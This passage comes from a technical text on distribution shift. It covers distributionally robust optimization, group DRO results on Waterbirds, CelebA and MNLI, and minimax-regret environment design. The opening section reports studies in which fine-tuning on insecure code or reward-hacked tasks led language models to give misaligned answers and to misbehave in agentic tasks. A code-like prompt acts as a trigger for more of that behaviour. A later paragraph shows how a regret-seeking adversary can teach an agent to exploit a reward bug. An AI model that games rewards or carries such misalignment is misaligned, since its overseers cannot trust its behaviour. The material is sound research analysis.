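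Finally, fine-tuning may merely weaken earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. However, Wang and colleagues found equally strong effects after supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so weakened safety training can't be the whole cause.

### Is this goal misgeneralization?

The insecure-code models only partly fit the definition of goal misgeneralization. The recovery that Wang and colleagues observed makes them capable in Shah and colleagues' sense. But the definition also requires behaviour consistent with an unintended goal, and a model that gives harmful answers 6% or 20% of the time is not consistently pursuing harm. Most of the tests also consist of single answers, and describing a single answer in terms of a goal adds little.

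Reward hacking comes closer, because the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks that take many steps. The training reward was wrong because it rewarded cheating, and the misbehaviour in other tasks went beyond anything it had rewarded. Langosco and colleagues' criterion is the score on the reward as written. By that criterion, the cheating in training comes from a badly specified reward. The criterion can't be applied to the misbehaviour in the other tasks, because nobody had written a reward for them.

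The cases also differ in the effect of better data. In CoinRun, a few levels with a randomly placed coin were enough to weaken the wrong goal. Dubiński and colleagues similarly mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in a code template. Training on the conversations penalised misbehaving everywhere, but no example in the mixture penalised misbehaving only when the prompt looks like code.

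## Can training for the worst case replace training for the average?

Training on the average lets a system fail badly in any situation that is rare enough. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) changes the objective to prevent this. The engineer picks a collection of distributions, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the parameters whose worst performance across the set is as good as possible.

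### The two objectives

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected loss under the training distribution P:

min_θ E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

DRO replaces P with the worst distribution Q in the uncertainty set **Q**:

min_θ max_{Q in **Q**} E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

The line fitted earlier to y = x², with 99% of the training inputs from [0, 1] and 1% from [1, 2], had an error of 0.007 on the first interval and 1.05 on the second. If the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the two intervals, the line with the smallest worst-case error is 2x − 2/3, the same line that importance weighting produced for inputs spread evenly over [0, 2]. Its error is 4/45 on each interval and therefore on every mixture. No line has a smaller worst case, because this one has the lowest possible average of the two errors, and the larger of two numbers is never below their average.

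Importance weighting required knowing the deployment mixture, while DRO assumed only that deployment would be some mixture of these two intervals. The robust line is still much worse than the ordinary one if all the inputs come from [0, 1], and its error rises to about 4.76 if they move to [2, 3], which is outside the mixtures DRO allowed for.

### Three kinds of uncertainty set

Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a ball around the training distribution. It contains every Q that satisfies

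D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(q/p) ] ≤ ρ

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and ρ is the radius. This distance is an *f-divergence*. The choice f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the χ² divergence. The ball excludes any Q that gives probability to situations with none under P. It therefore covers changes in how often known situations occur, but not missing support, however large ρ is.

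A *Wasserstein ball* instead defines distance as how far probability has to move, on average, to turn P into Q. Shifting every image by a few pixels gives a nearby distribution even if none of the shifted images could have occurred in training. The ball therefore covers small perturbations and some inputs outside the training support, but the worst case is harder to compute. Engineers often approximate it with adversarial training, which alters the training inputs to raise the loss before each update. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) warns that the extra freedom can admit very extreme distributions and make the trained model too conservative.

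The third kind of set consists of all mixtures of known groups. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered, and those combinations may become more or less common as medical practice changes. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Minimising the worst-case expected loss over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimising the loss of the worst group.

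### How a divergence ball reweights the data

Let L = q/p. Then E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[Lℓ], as in importance weighting. Because q is unknown, DRO uses the weights L that maximize the expected loss within the ball.

In the simplest case, the only limit is that no weight may exceed 1/α. The worst weights are then 1/α for the fraction α of examples with the highest losses and 0 for the rest. Suppose ten examples have eight losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. Their average is 0.48. With α = 0.2, the two hardest examples get a weight of 5 and the others get nothing, so the objective is 2. This quantity is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α. It can also be written as

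CVaR_α = min_η { η + (1/α) E_P[ max(ℓ − η, 0) ] }

so a learner can minimise over θ and the threshold η together, without a separate search for the worst distribution. In the example, η = 1 gives 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.

Other divergences spread the weight more smoothly. With χ², an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds a threshold, and with KL the weight grows exponentially with the loss. For large datasets, Duchi and Namkoong compute the worst weights for the current parameters, take a gradient step on the weighted loss, and repeat. The method needs no group labels, and CVaR_α bounds the average loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, even a group nobody has identified.

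For classifiers, however, training for the worst case can give no more protection than training for the average. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that when the loss counts errors, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error, until the worst-case error reaches 100%. Every error adds the same loss, so the weight that the worst case puts on errors depends only on how many there are.

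In the hospital example, the program that reads the scanner mark is wrong in 5% of training cases, and the one that reads the shadow on the lung is wrong in 10%. With α = 0.2, their worst-case error rates are 25% and 50%, so the first program still has the lower one. The result changes if the worst case is instead the worst of four groups, one for each combination of mark and diagnosis. The first program is always wrong in the two groups where the mark contradicts the diagnosis. The second is wrong 10% of the time in every group, assuming its errors don't depend on the mark, so it has the lower worst-case error.

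In practice, training uses smooth losses such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues showed that robust training with these losses finds solutions that ordinary training could also find with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They concluded that the ball of distributions is too wide for classification and recommended sets with more structure, such as groups.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

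Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the group version, known as *group DRO*, on three tasks with a known spurious correlation:

- Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men.
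- MNLI, the sentence pairs on which McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT. Words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. Of 206,175 training pairs, 1,521 contain such a word although the first sentence implies the second.

Each combination of answer and spurious cue forms a group, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The network doesn't receive the group label as an input. The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and, after each example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight. This adds less than 5% to ordinary training time.

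The table gives test accuracies in per cent. In the standard setting, the networks trained until they fitted the training data. The other two settings restricted them, one with a strong penalty on large weights and the other by stopping training early.

| Task and setting | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
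| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

### Why the objective alone changed so little

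In the standard setting, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MNLI. It did gain 17 points on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there too. The ordinary networks already classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. A network with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both objectives, since its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero. The failure appeared only on new examples of the rare group, which neither objective constrains directly once the training loss is zero. This is another case of underspecification, in which the two objectives share the same set of best solutions and the learner's inductive bias determines which one training finds.

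Regularization is any restriction that stops a network from fitting the data perfectly. With ordinary training, a regularized network fits the rare group poorly, because errors there barely affect the average. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore fell from 60.0% to 21.3% with the strong penalty. Under group DRO, the network has to fit the rare group, even if it fits the others less well, and the restriction also keeps it from merely memorising the 56 images in that group.

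The penalty has to be far stronger than usual. The standard coefficient is 0.0001, but Sagawa and colleagues used 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. For the BERT model on MNLI, stronger penalties did not help, and only early stopping did.

The model still generalised worse on small groups than on large ones. To correct this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a tunable constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

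### Simple rebalancing

Sagawa and colleagues tried to improve accuracy on rare groups by sampling every group equally often, so that the network saw more of them. With each method tuned, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. Equal sampling did not help on MNLI, where its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

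Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with more tuning and added CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not. They also tried discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
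|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Discarding data leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images, but it still gave the highest score on that dataset. Group DRO's lead over ordinary training on Waterbirds shrank from about 28 points to less than 2, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for good settings for ordinary training. They chose among trained models by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which requires group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group score fell by about 15 points for both ordinary training and group DRO. Switching from ordinary training to group DRO raised the score by only 7 points on average over the four tasks, so how they selected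 a model mattered more than which objective they trained it on.

Discarding data also depends less on strong regularization than group DRO does. When Idrissi and colleagues removed the strong regularization, discarding data lost 1.5 points and group DRO lost 10.3. Reweighting an example that the network already fits perfectly has little effect, whereas deleting it changes what the network has to fit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves for one kind of linear classifier that discarding data can lower worst-group error if extreme feature values are fairly common.

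Group DRO still performed clearly better on MNLI. Only about 7% of MNLI pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious cue is mild, and balancing by deletion would leave 9,126 of 206,175 examples. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that losing so much data cancels the benefit of balancing. In group DRO, the groups' losses determine how far the weight shifts.

### Results since 2023

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. The algorithms improved results for only some kinds of shift between groups, and raising worst-group accuracy could worsen other measures. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise engineers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar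 to their own problem.

Researchers still use group DRO as a standard comparison. *SAGE* (2026) reports that it reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while ordinary training reached 73.2% and 44.6%. These gaps are much wider than those Idrissi and colleagues found, but here ordinary training had no group labels, even for model selection. DFR, which trains a network and then refits only its final layer on balanced data, scored 92.9% and 88.3%. A network can therefore learn useful features from ordinary training and still combine them badly in its final layer.

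Without group labels, the gains are smaller. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. Ordinary training of a small network averaged 72.1 overall and 44.7 on the worst group. Among the robust objectives, CVaR scored 69.1 and 45.6, χ² scored 70.0 and 47.8, and KL scored 69.0 and 43.2, below ordinary training on both measures. XGBoost, a common method based on decision trees, scored 72.9 and 46.0 without a robust objective.

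*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also applies the approach to language models. It treats difficulty levels as the groups, so that a model can't raise its training score mainly through easy or common problems.

### Mislabelled examples attract weight

A mislabelled example has a high loss because its label is wrong, and a worst-case objective can't distinguish it from a correctly labelled example of a rare group. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, two worst-case methods, CVaR and χ², were less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and on the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. After Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 records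 that an ordinary model fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, both methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the worst-case methods got much worse again.

At each step, their remedy ignores the small fraction of examples with the highest losses and applies the robust objective to the rest. This improved performance and stability. But the fraction must be at least as large as the share of bad data, and a rare group may be smaller than that. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of their training set, so a filter that drops the 2% of examples with the highest losses could discard them all. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the filtering algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated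 data.

### Wide sets make models timid

Protecting against unlikely distributions reduces accuracy on likely ones. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this by choosing a single number to predict for several populations. Suppose that 90% of people belong to a population with mean 0 and 10% to one with mean 10. Ordinary training with squared error predicts 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the CVaR solution moves to 5, halfway between the means, which is a poor prediction for both groups. In a simulation with 100 training points, they also found that the most robust model did worst when the distribution stayed the same and best after a large shift.

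Operations researchers call this loss in performance the "price of robustness". For example, in *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025), a Wasserstein method outperformed the competing method whenever the simulated population shifted and did worse when it did not. The simulation also gave the Wasserstein method the correct size of the shift, which is an unusual advantage.

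Training for the worst case doesn't have to make a model too cautious. Training for the worst case within a Wasserstein ball can work as a form of regularization, which helps even without a shift. In one set of regression tests in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025), the robust method improved on ordinary training by 9.7% without a shift and by 4.8% when the probability of a shift was 0.25. The gain was smaller under the shift, where one might expect the method to help most.

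### Someone has to choose the set

Engineers have to choose the groups or the radius before they know what deployment will bring. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO also needs a group label for every training and validation example, which engineers often lack. Sagawa and colleagues argue that many real shifts, such as changes in patient demographics, fit known groups, and that their method still worked in supplementary tests with imperfect groups.

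The mix of cases within a known group may also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the mix inside the rare group. Most methods lost worst-group accuracy, and one that had done very well on the original CelebA dataset fell by about 34.7%. The paper proposes training against a wider set of distributions, in which each group's own distribution can also vary. That helped in these tests, but the engineer now has to decide how much variation to allow.

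Duchi and Namkoong leave open how to choose the divergence and radius for divergence balls. They suggest sorting the training data by the value to be predicted, splitting it into five parts, and choosing the settings that do best on the worst part. This uses variation within the training data as a stand-in for future shifts.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, analyse the choice of radius for Wasserstein balls. With radius r, the excess loss in deployment is at most

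K · (distance from the ball to the deployment distribution) + (a penalty that grows with r) + (terms that do not depend on r)

where K limits how fast the loss can change as an input moves. For ordinary training, the distance runs from the training distribution itself, and there is no penalty. A larger ball comes closer to the deployment distribution or contains it, which lowers the first term and raises the second. The best radius therefore depends on the size of the shift, so the engineer needs some information about it. If she knows roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction, their analysis favours DRO. If she knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, it can favour *robust satisficing*, which sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly losses may rise above it as the distribution moves away.

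### Optimal for a chosen set

Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program maximises Σ p(E) V(l, M, E) for one distribution p. The robust version maximises the smallest value of that sum over all p in a chosen set, so the two are the same when the set contains only one distribution. The robust objective still ignores any environment that has probability zero under every distribution in the set. In CoinRun, group DRO could give more weight to the few levels with a randomly placed coin if someone had labelled them, but it would not help if every training level had the coin at the end.

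Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the robust solution also minimizes the average loss on some distribution in the set. For the straight line, that distribution is the equal mixture of the two intervals. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so such a distribution may not exist. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.6 on each of two groups, a second has a loss of 0 on the first group and 1 on the other, and a third has the reverse. The first solution has the lowest worst-case loss. But whatever weights the engineer gives the groups, the second or third has an average loss of at most 0.5, so no fixed reweighting of the data selects the robust solution.

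In reinforcement learning, the worst case may be an environment where no policy can do well. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy scores zero there, so maximising the lowest return can't distinguish good policies from bad ones. Regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best achievable return, is zero in that maze for every policy, which is one reason to minimise the largest regret instead.

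## Does minimizing worst-case regret prevent pursuit of the wrong goal?

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a decision-maker should select the choice whose largest regret is smallest. For policies and levels, this *minimax regret* criterion is

min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

where G is the regret of policy π in level θ. Abraham Wald's older *maximin* criterion instead selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, max_π min_θ V(π; θ).

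### Three types of maze

Suppose training includes three types of maze. In type A the cheese is in the corner, in type B it is somewhere else, and in type U walls block all access to it. One policy always goes to the corner. Another looks for the cheese, which makes it slightly slower. The best achievable score is 1 in types A and B and 0 in type U.

| Policy | A (98%) | B (1%) | U (1%) | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
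|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Look for the cheese | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9792 | 0 | 0.1 |

The corner policy has the higher average return, but by only 0.0008. If type B made up more than about 1.1% of the mazes, the cheese policy would have the higher average. The two policies have the same lowest return because of type U. Without those mazes, the lowest return would be 0 for the corner policy and 0.9 for the cheese policy, so maximin would pick the cheese policy. Minimax regret picks the cheese policy with or without type U, however rare type B is.

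Ignoring the probabilities can lower average return. A policy that scored 0.92 in both A and B would have a maximum regret of 0.08, so minimax regret would rank it above the cheese policy, although its average return is only 0.91. That choice makes sense only if the designer doubts that type A will be as common in deployment as in training.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proved that minimax regret selects a successful policy under certain conditions. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores within either group. If some policy then succeeds in every level where success is possible, every minimax regret policy does too. This is because the successful policy's regret is always smaller than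 the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap.

One of their examples has five levels. A steady policy scores 75 in all of them. Five other policies each score 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. If 75 counts as a success, only the steady policy succeeds in every level. Its largest regret is 25, against 100 for the others, so minimax regret selects it. Training to maximize average return would never select it, because whatever probabilities the levels have, the average returns of the five other policies have a mean of 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy.

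### A game that finds high-regret levels

A training algorithm has to find the levels where regret is large to minimise the largest regret. Dennis and colleagues call the general problem of choosing training levels *unsupervised environment design*. The designer specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls and the goal, and an algorithm chooses the settings on which the policy trains. The simplest algorithm, *domain randomization*, samples the settings from a fixed distribution.

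The PAIRED algorithm trains three networks together. The *protagonist* is the agent the engineers want, the *antagonist* is a second agent, and the *adversary* builds the levels. In the maze experiments, the adversary places the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a grid, and both agents play the maze several times. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return, and trains the adversary to increase it.

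Both agents score zero in an unsolvable maze, so the adversary gets no reward for building one. Agents get more reward for solving a maze faster, so the antagonist scores higher in easy mazes. The adversary therefore gets the most reward for building the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. The mazes become harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested agents on human-designed mazes. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, agents trained against a maximin adversary in 10%, and agents trained by domain randomization in none. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other agents in none. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each. On a simulated one-legged robot, a maximin adversary at full strength made the task impossible and drove the reward to zero.

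A success rate of 18% is far from solving every solvable maze. The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, where the adversary and antagonist together play their best response to the protagonist and no network can gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the same condition, but training may never meet it.

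### Two theorems about the wrong goal

PAIRED's agents failed because they got lost while pursuing the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether minimizing worst-case regret also corrects the goal an agent pursues.

They call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training in such a level can't penalise a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. Type B in the table is C-distinguishing for every C below 1. The constant C also sets how large a shortfall counts, which earlier work left vague. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization never formally specifies how little reward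 counts as low.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about average return then states that, if α ≤ ε, some policy has both of these properties:

- Its average return in training is within ε of the best.
- In deployment it pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal.

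The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere, in the most harmful way that is still optimal for the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, a policy can be within 0.01 of the best in training and more than 0.8 below the best in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. It does not account for inductive bias, so it does not give the probability that training will find one.

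They prove that any policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible also has a return within ε of the best on any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. They assume that the policy can observe which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in every level and the smallest possible largest regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average return over any mixture of levels is within ε of the best.

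If the adversary finds levels whose regret is only within η of the largest, the bound becomes ε + η. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution is within ε of minimax regret.

For the same ε, the two theorems require very different things of training. In the maze table, a policy that scored 1 in types A and B would average 0.99, so the corner policy is within 0.01 of the best average. To be within 0.01 of minimax regret, a policy must lose at most 0.01 in every maze, including the rarest, and neither policy in the table does. The regret theorem assumes that training has met this standard, and most of the practical difficulty is in meeting it.

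### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three small worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. A mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

| World | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share at which domain randomization stops failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
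| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate places | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Below the shares in the last column, agents trained by domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. In the CoinRun experiments, a share of 2% was enough to weaken the wrong goal considerably.

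The experiments used two algorithms to approximate minimax regret. *Prioritized level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the current policy's regret in them and keeps the ones with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on levels from the store. ACCEL does the same but also edits stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, the edits could make slight variations of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

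Both algorithms can use a rare level many times. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, domain randomization would sample only about 16 such levels in a run of 200 million steps. ACCEL can fill its store with variations on the first few it finds.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods pursued the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. The worlds are simple enough that Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute the exact regret. When they gave it to ACCEL, the method produced the intended goal in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. Replay with estimated regret was the least reliable of the regret-based methods. Regret-based training took roughly twice as long to run.

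In the dish world, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing at a share of one in 1,000 when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The shares in the table also depend on the learner's inductive bias. In the dish world, the network received the dish's position in six copies and the cheese's position in one, which biased it towards the dish. Without the extra copies, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The extra copies made it much less robust but hardly affected the regret-based methods.

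The order in which an adversary introduces levels may also matter, though neither theorem covers it. Brown and Young found that when two successive goals shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the training stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Distinguishing levels may therefore have less effect if they arrive after the agent has learned to value the dish than if they arrive at the start of training.

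Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced regret with low return in the same algorithms, which turns them into maximin training. In most runs with the cheese in the corner, about 80% of the stored levels had no route to the cheese, compared with at most 18% of newly generated levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from.

### Estimating the best achievable return

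In one case, keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. It estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average there. In levels with many keys and few chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so this method underestimates the best possible return.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible return in a level with ten keys is 2.9. The agent averages 1.1 there, and its highest score so far is 1.2. Its true regret is 1.8, but the estimate, its highest score minus its average, is 0.1. In an ordinary level it averages 2.3 and its highest score is 2.8, so the estimate is 0.5. The algorithm keeps the ordinary level and discards the level that would have corrected the goal. ACCEL then compounds the mistake by making edited copies of the ordinary level.

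*TRACED* (2025) describes two common substitutes for true regret. Like the estimate above, *MaxMC* uses the highest return achieved so far. *Positive value loss* uses the agent's forecasts of its return. It averages the amounts by which events turned out better than forecast, counting those that turned out worse as zero. An agent that runs to an empty corner and correctly forecasts a return of zero would have a positive value loss of zero, even if its true regret were close to 1.

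PAIRED's antagonist has a similar weakness. If the antagonist has also learned to go to the corner, both agents score zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so the estimated regret is zero. This isn't an equilibrium, because the antagonist could raise its score by fetching the cheese, but training may not lead it to do so. If the antagonist and the adversary don't coordinate, Dennis and colleagues' equilibrium result guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level.

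The exact calculation doesn't scale. For keys and chests, it compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting things in each level. An engineer who could compute the best return in a realistic task would already have most of the solution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more optimistic about the long run, arguing that more capable systems should also make better adversaries, so the method should improve as the danger grows. That seems right for searching through levels, but a more capable antagonist helps only if it pursues the intended goal.

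### Missing levels and wrong rewards

The regret theorem covers only deployment levels that the adversary can draw. If a game's designer has fixed the coin to the end of every level, no adversary can move it. Replay also requires the level generator to produce the relevant levels, because it can store only what the generator produces. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, replay could not find any. ACCEL could still prevent the failure once the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place.

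Unlike group DRO, the regret-based methods need no group labels, and the designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent will learn. But the designer does have to let the relevant feature of the environment vary, which is easy in a simulated maze. For real-world systems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to simulators and learned world models, which would have to represent rare situations accurately.

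The reward must also be right in those situations. Engineers usually check a reward function against common cases, but a regret-maximising adversary looks for unusual ones. Suppose a bug gives 5 points for standing on a certain tile in a few rare levels, where fetching the cheese gives 1. An agent that fetches the cheese has a regret of 4 there, more than in any ordinary level, so the adversary will propose those levels until the agent learns to stand on the tile. Training for average reward might never have taught the agent to exploit the bug. This case fits a definition by Skalse and colleagues, cited in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, in which a reward is *hackable* if it ranks one policy above another that is better under the true reward. Minimax regret addresses wrong goals learned despite a correct reward, but it can make a faulty reward more harmful.

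### Programs that can't avoid regret

A program that sees only part of its situation, or has too little time to respond to it, may have no policy with low regret everywhere. Russell and Subramanian's three rules show this, since no program can observe the deadline before it arrives. The best scores for deadlines of 2–5, 5–7 and 7–10 seconds are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives these regrets:

| Program | Deadline 2–5 s | Deadline 5–7 s | Deadline 7–10 s | Largest regret |
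|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| r3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r1r2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

No other fixed sequence of the rules has a largest regret below 0.2. The programs r2 and r1r2 had the same average return when deadlines were uniform, but minimax regret selects r2. Minimax regret also limits the loss in return when the distribution of deadlines shifts, because r2 is never more than 0.2 below the best program for any distribution of deadlines up to 10 seconds.

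Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their regret theorem to restricted sets of policies like this one. In deployment, a policy within ε of minimax regret scores within ε + g of the best available policy. Here g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest regret achievable on the deployment distribution. If all deadlines fall between 8 and 10 seconds, r3 has no regret, so g is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. Then r2 scores 0.5 and r3 scores 0.7, a shortfall of 0.2, which is the most the bound allows. The guarantee can therefore be weak for a limited program, and it is weakest when the deployment distribution is easy and some other distribution is hard.

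Unavoidable regret can also stop training from correcting a wrong goal. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 for one of the two cheese positions. An adversary that maximises regret will keep proposing these levels, even when the agent has nothing left to learn from them. If going to the corner gives the agent a regret of only 0.4 in other levels, the adversary will not propose those, and the agent will keep its wrong goal.

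Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning stagnates in this way. They proposed a stricter objective, which only some minimax regret policies meet because it also requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning where training on the highest-regret levels had stalled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement for agents that can't observe their level, but their own experiments used only worlds that the agent could see in full.

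## What happens when a system changes the distribution it faces?

The tree-chopping agent that Shah and colleagues trained caused its own distribution shift by clearing its forest, and then earned almost nothing. Many systems also affect the data they face. A robot's steering determines what its camera records next, and a bank's credit scores affect who repays. In such cases, engineers can't search for the best program for a fixed deployment distribution, because the distribution depends on the program.

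### Small mistakes in unfamiliar states

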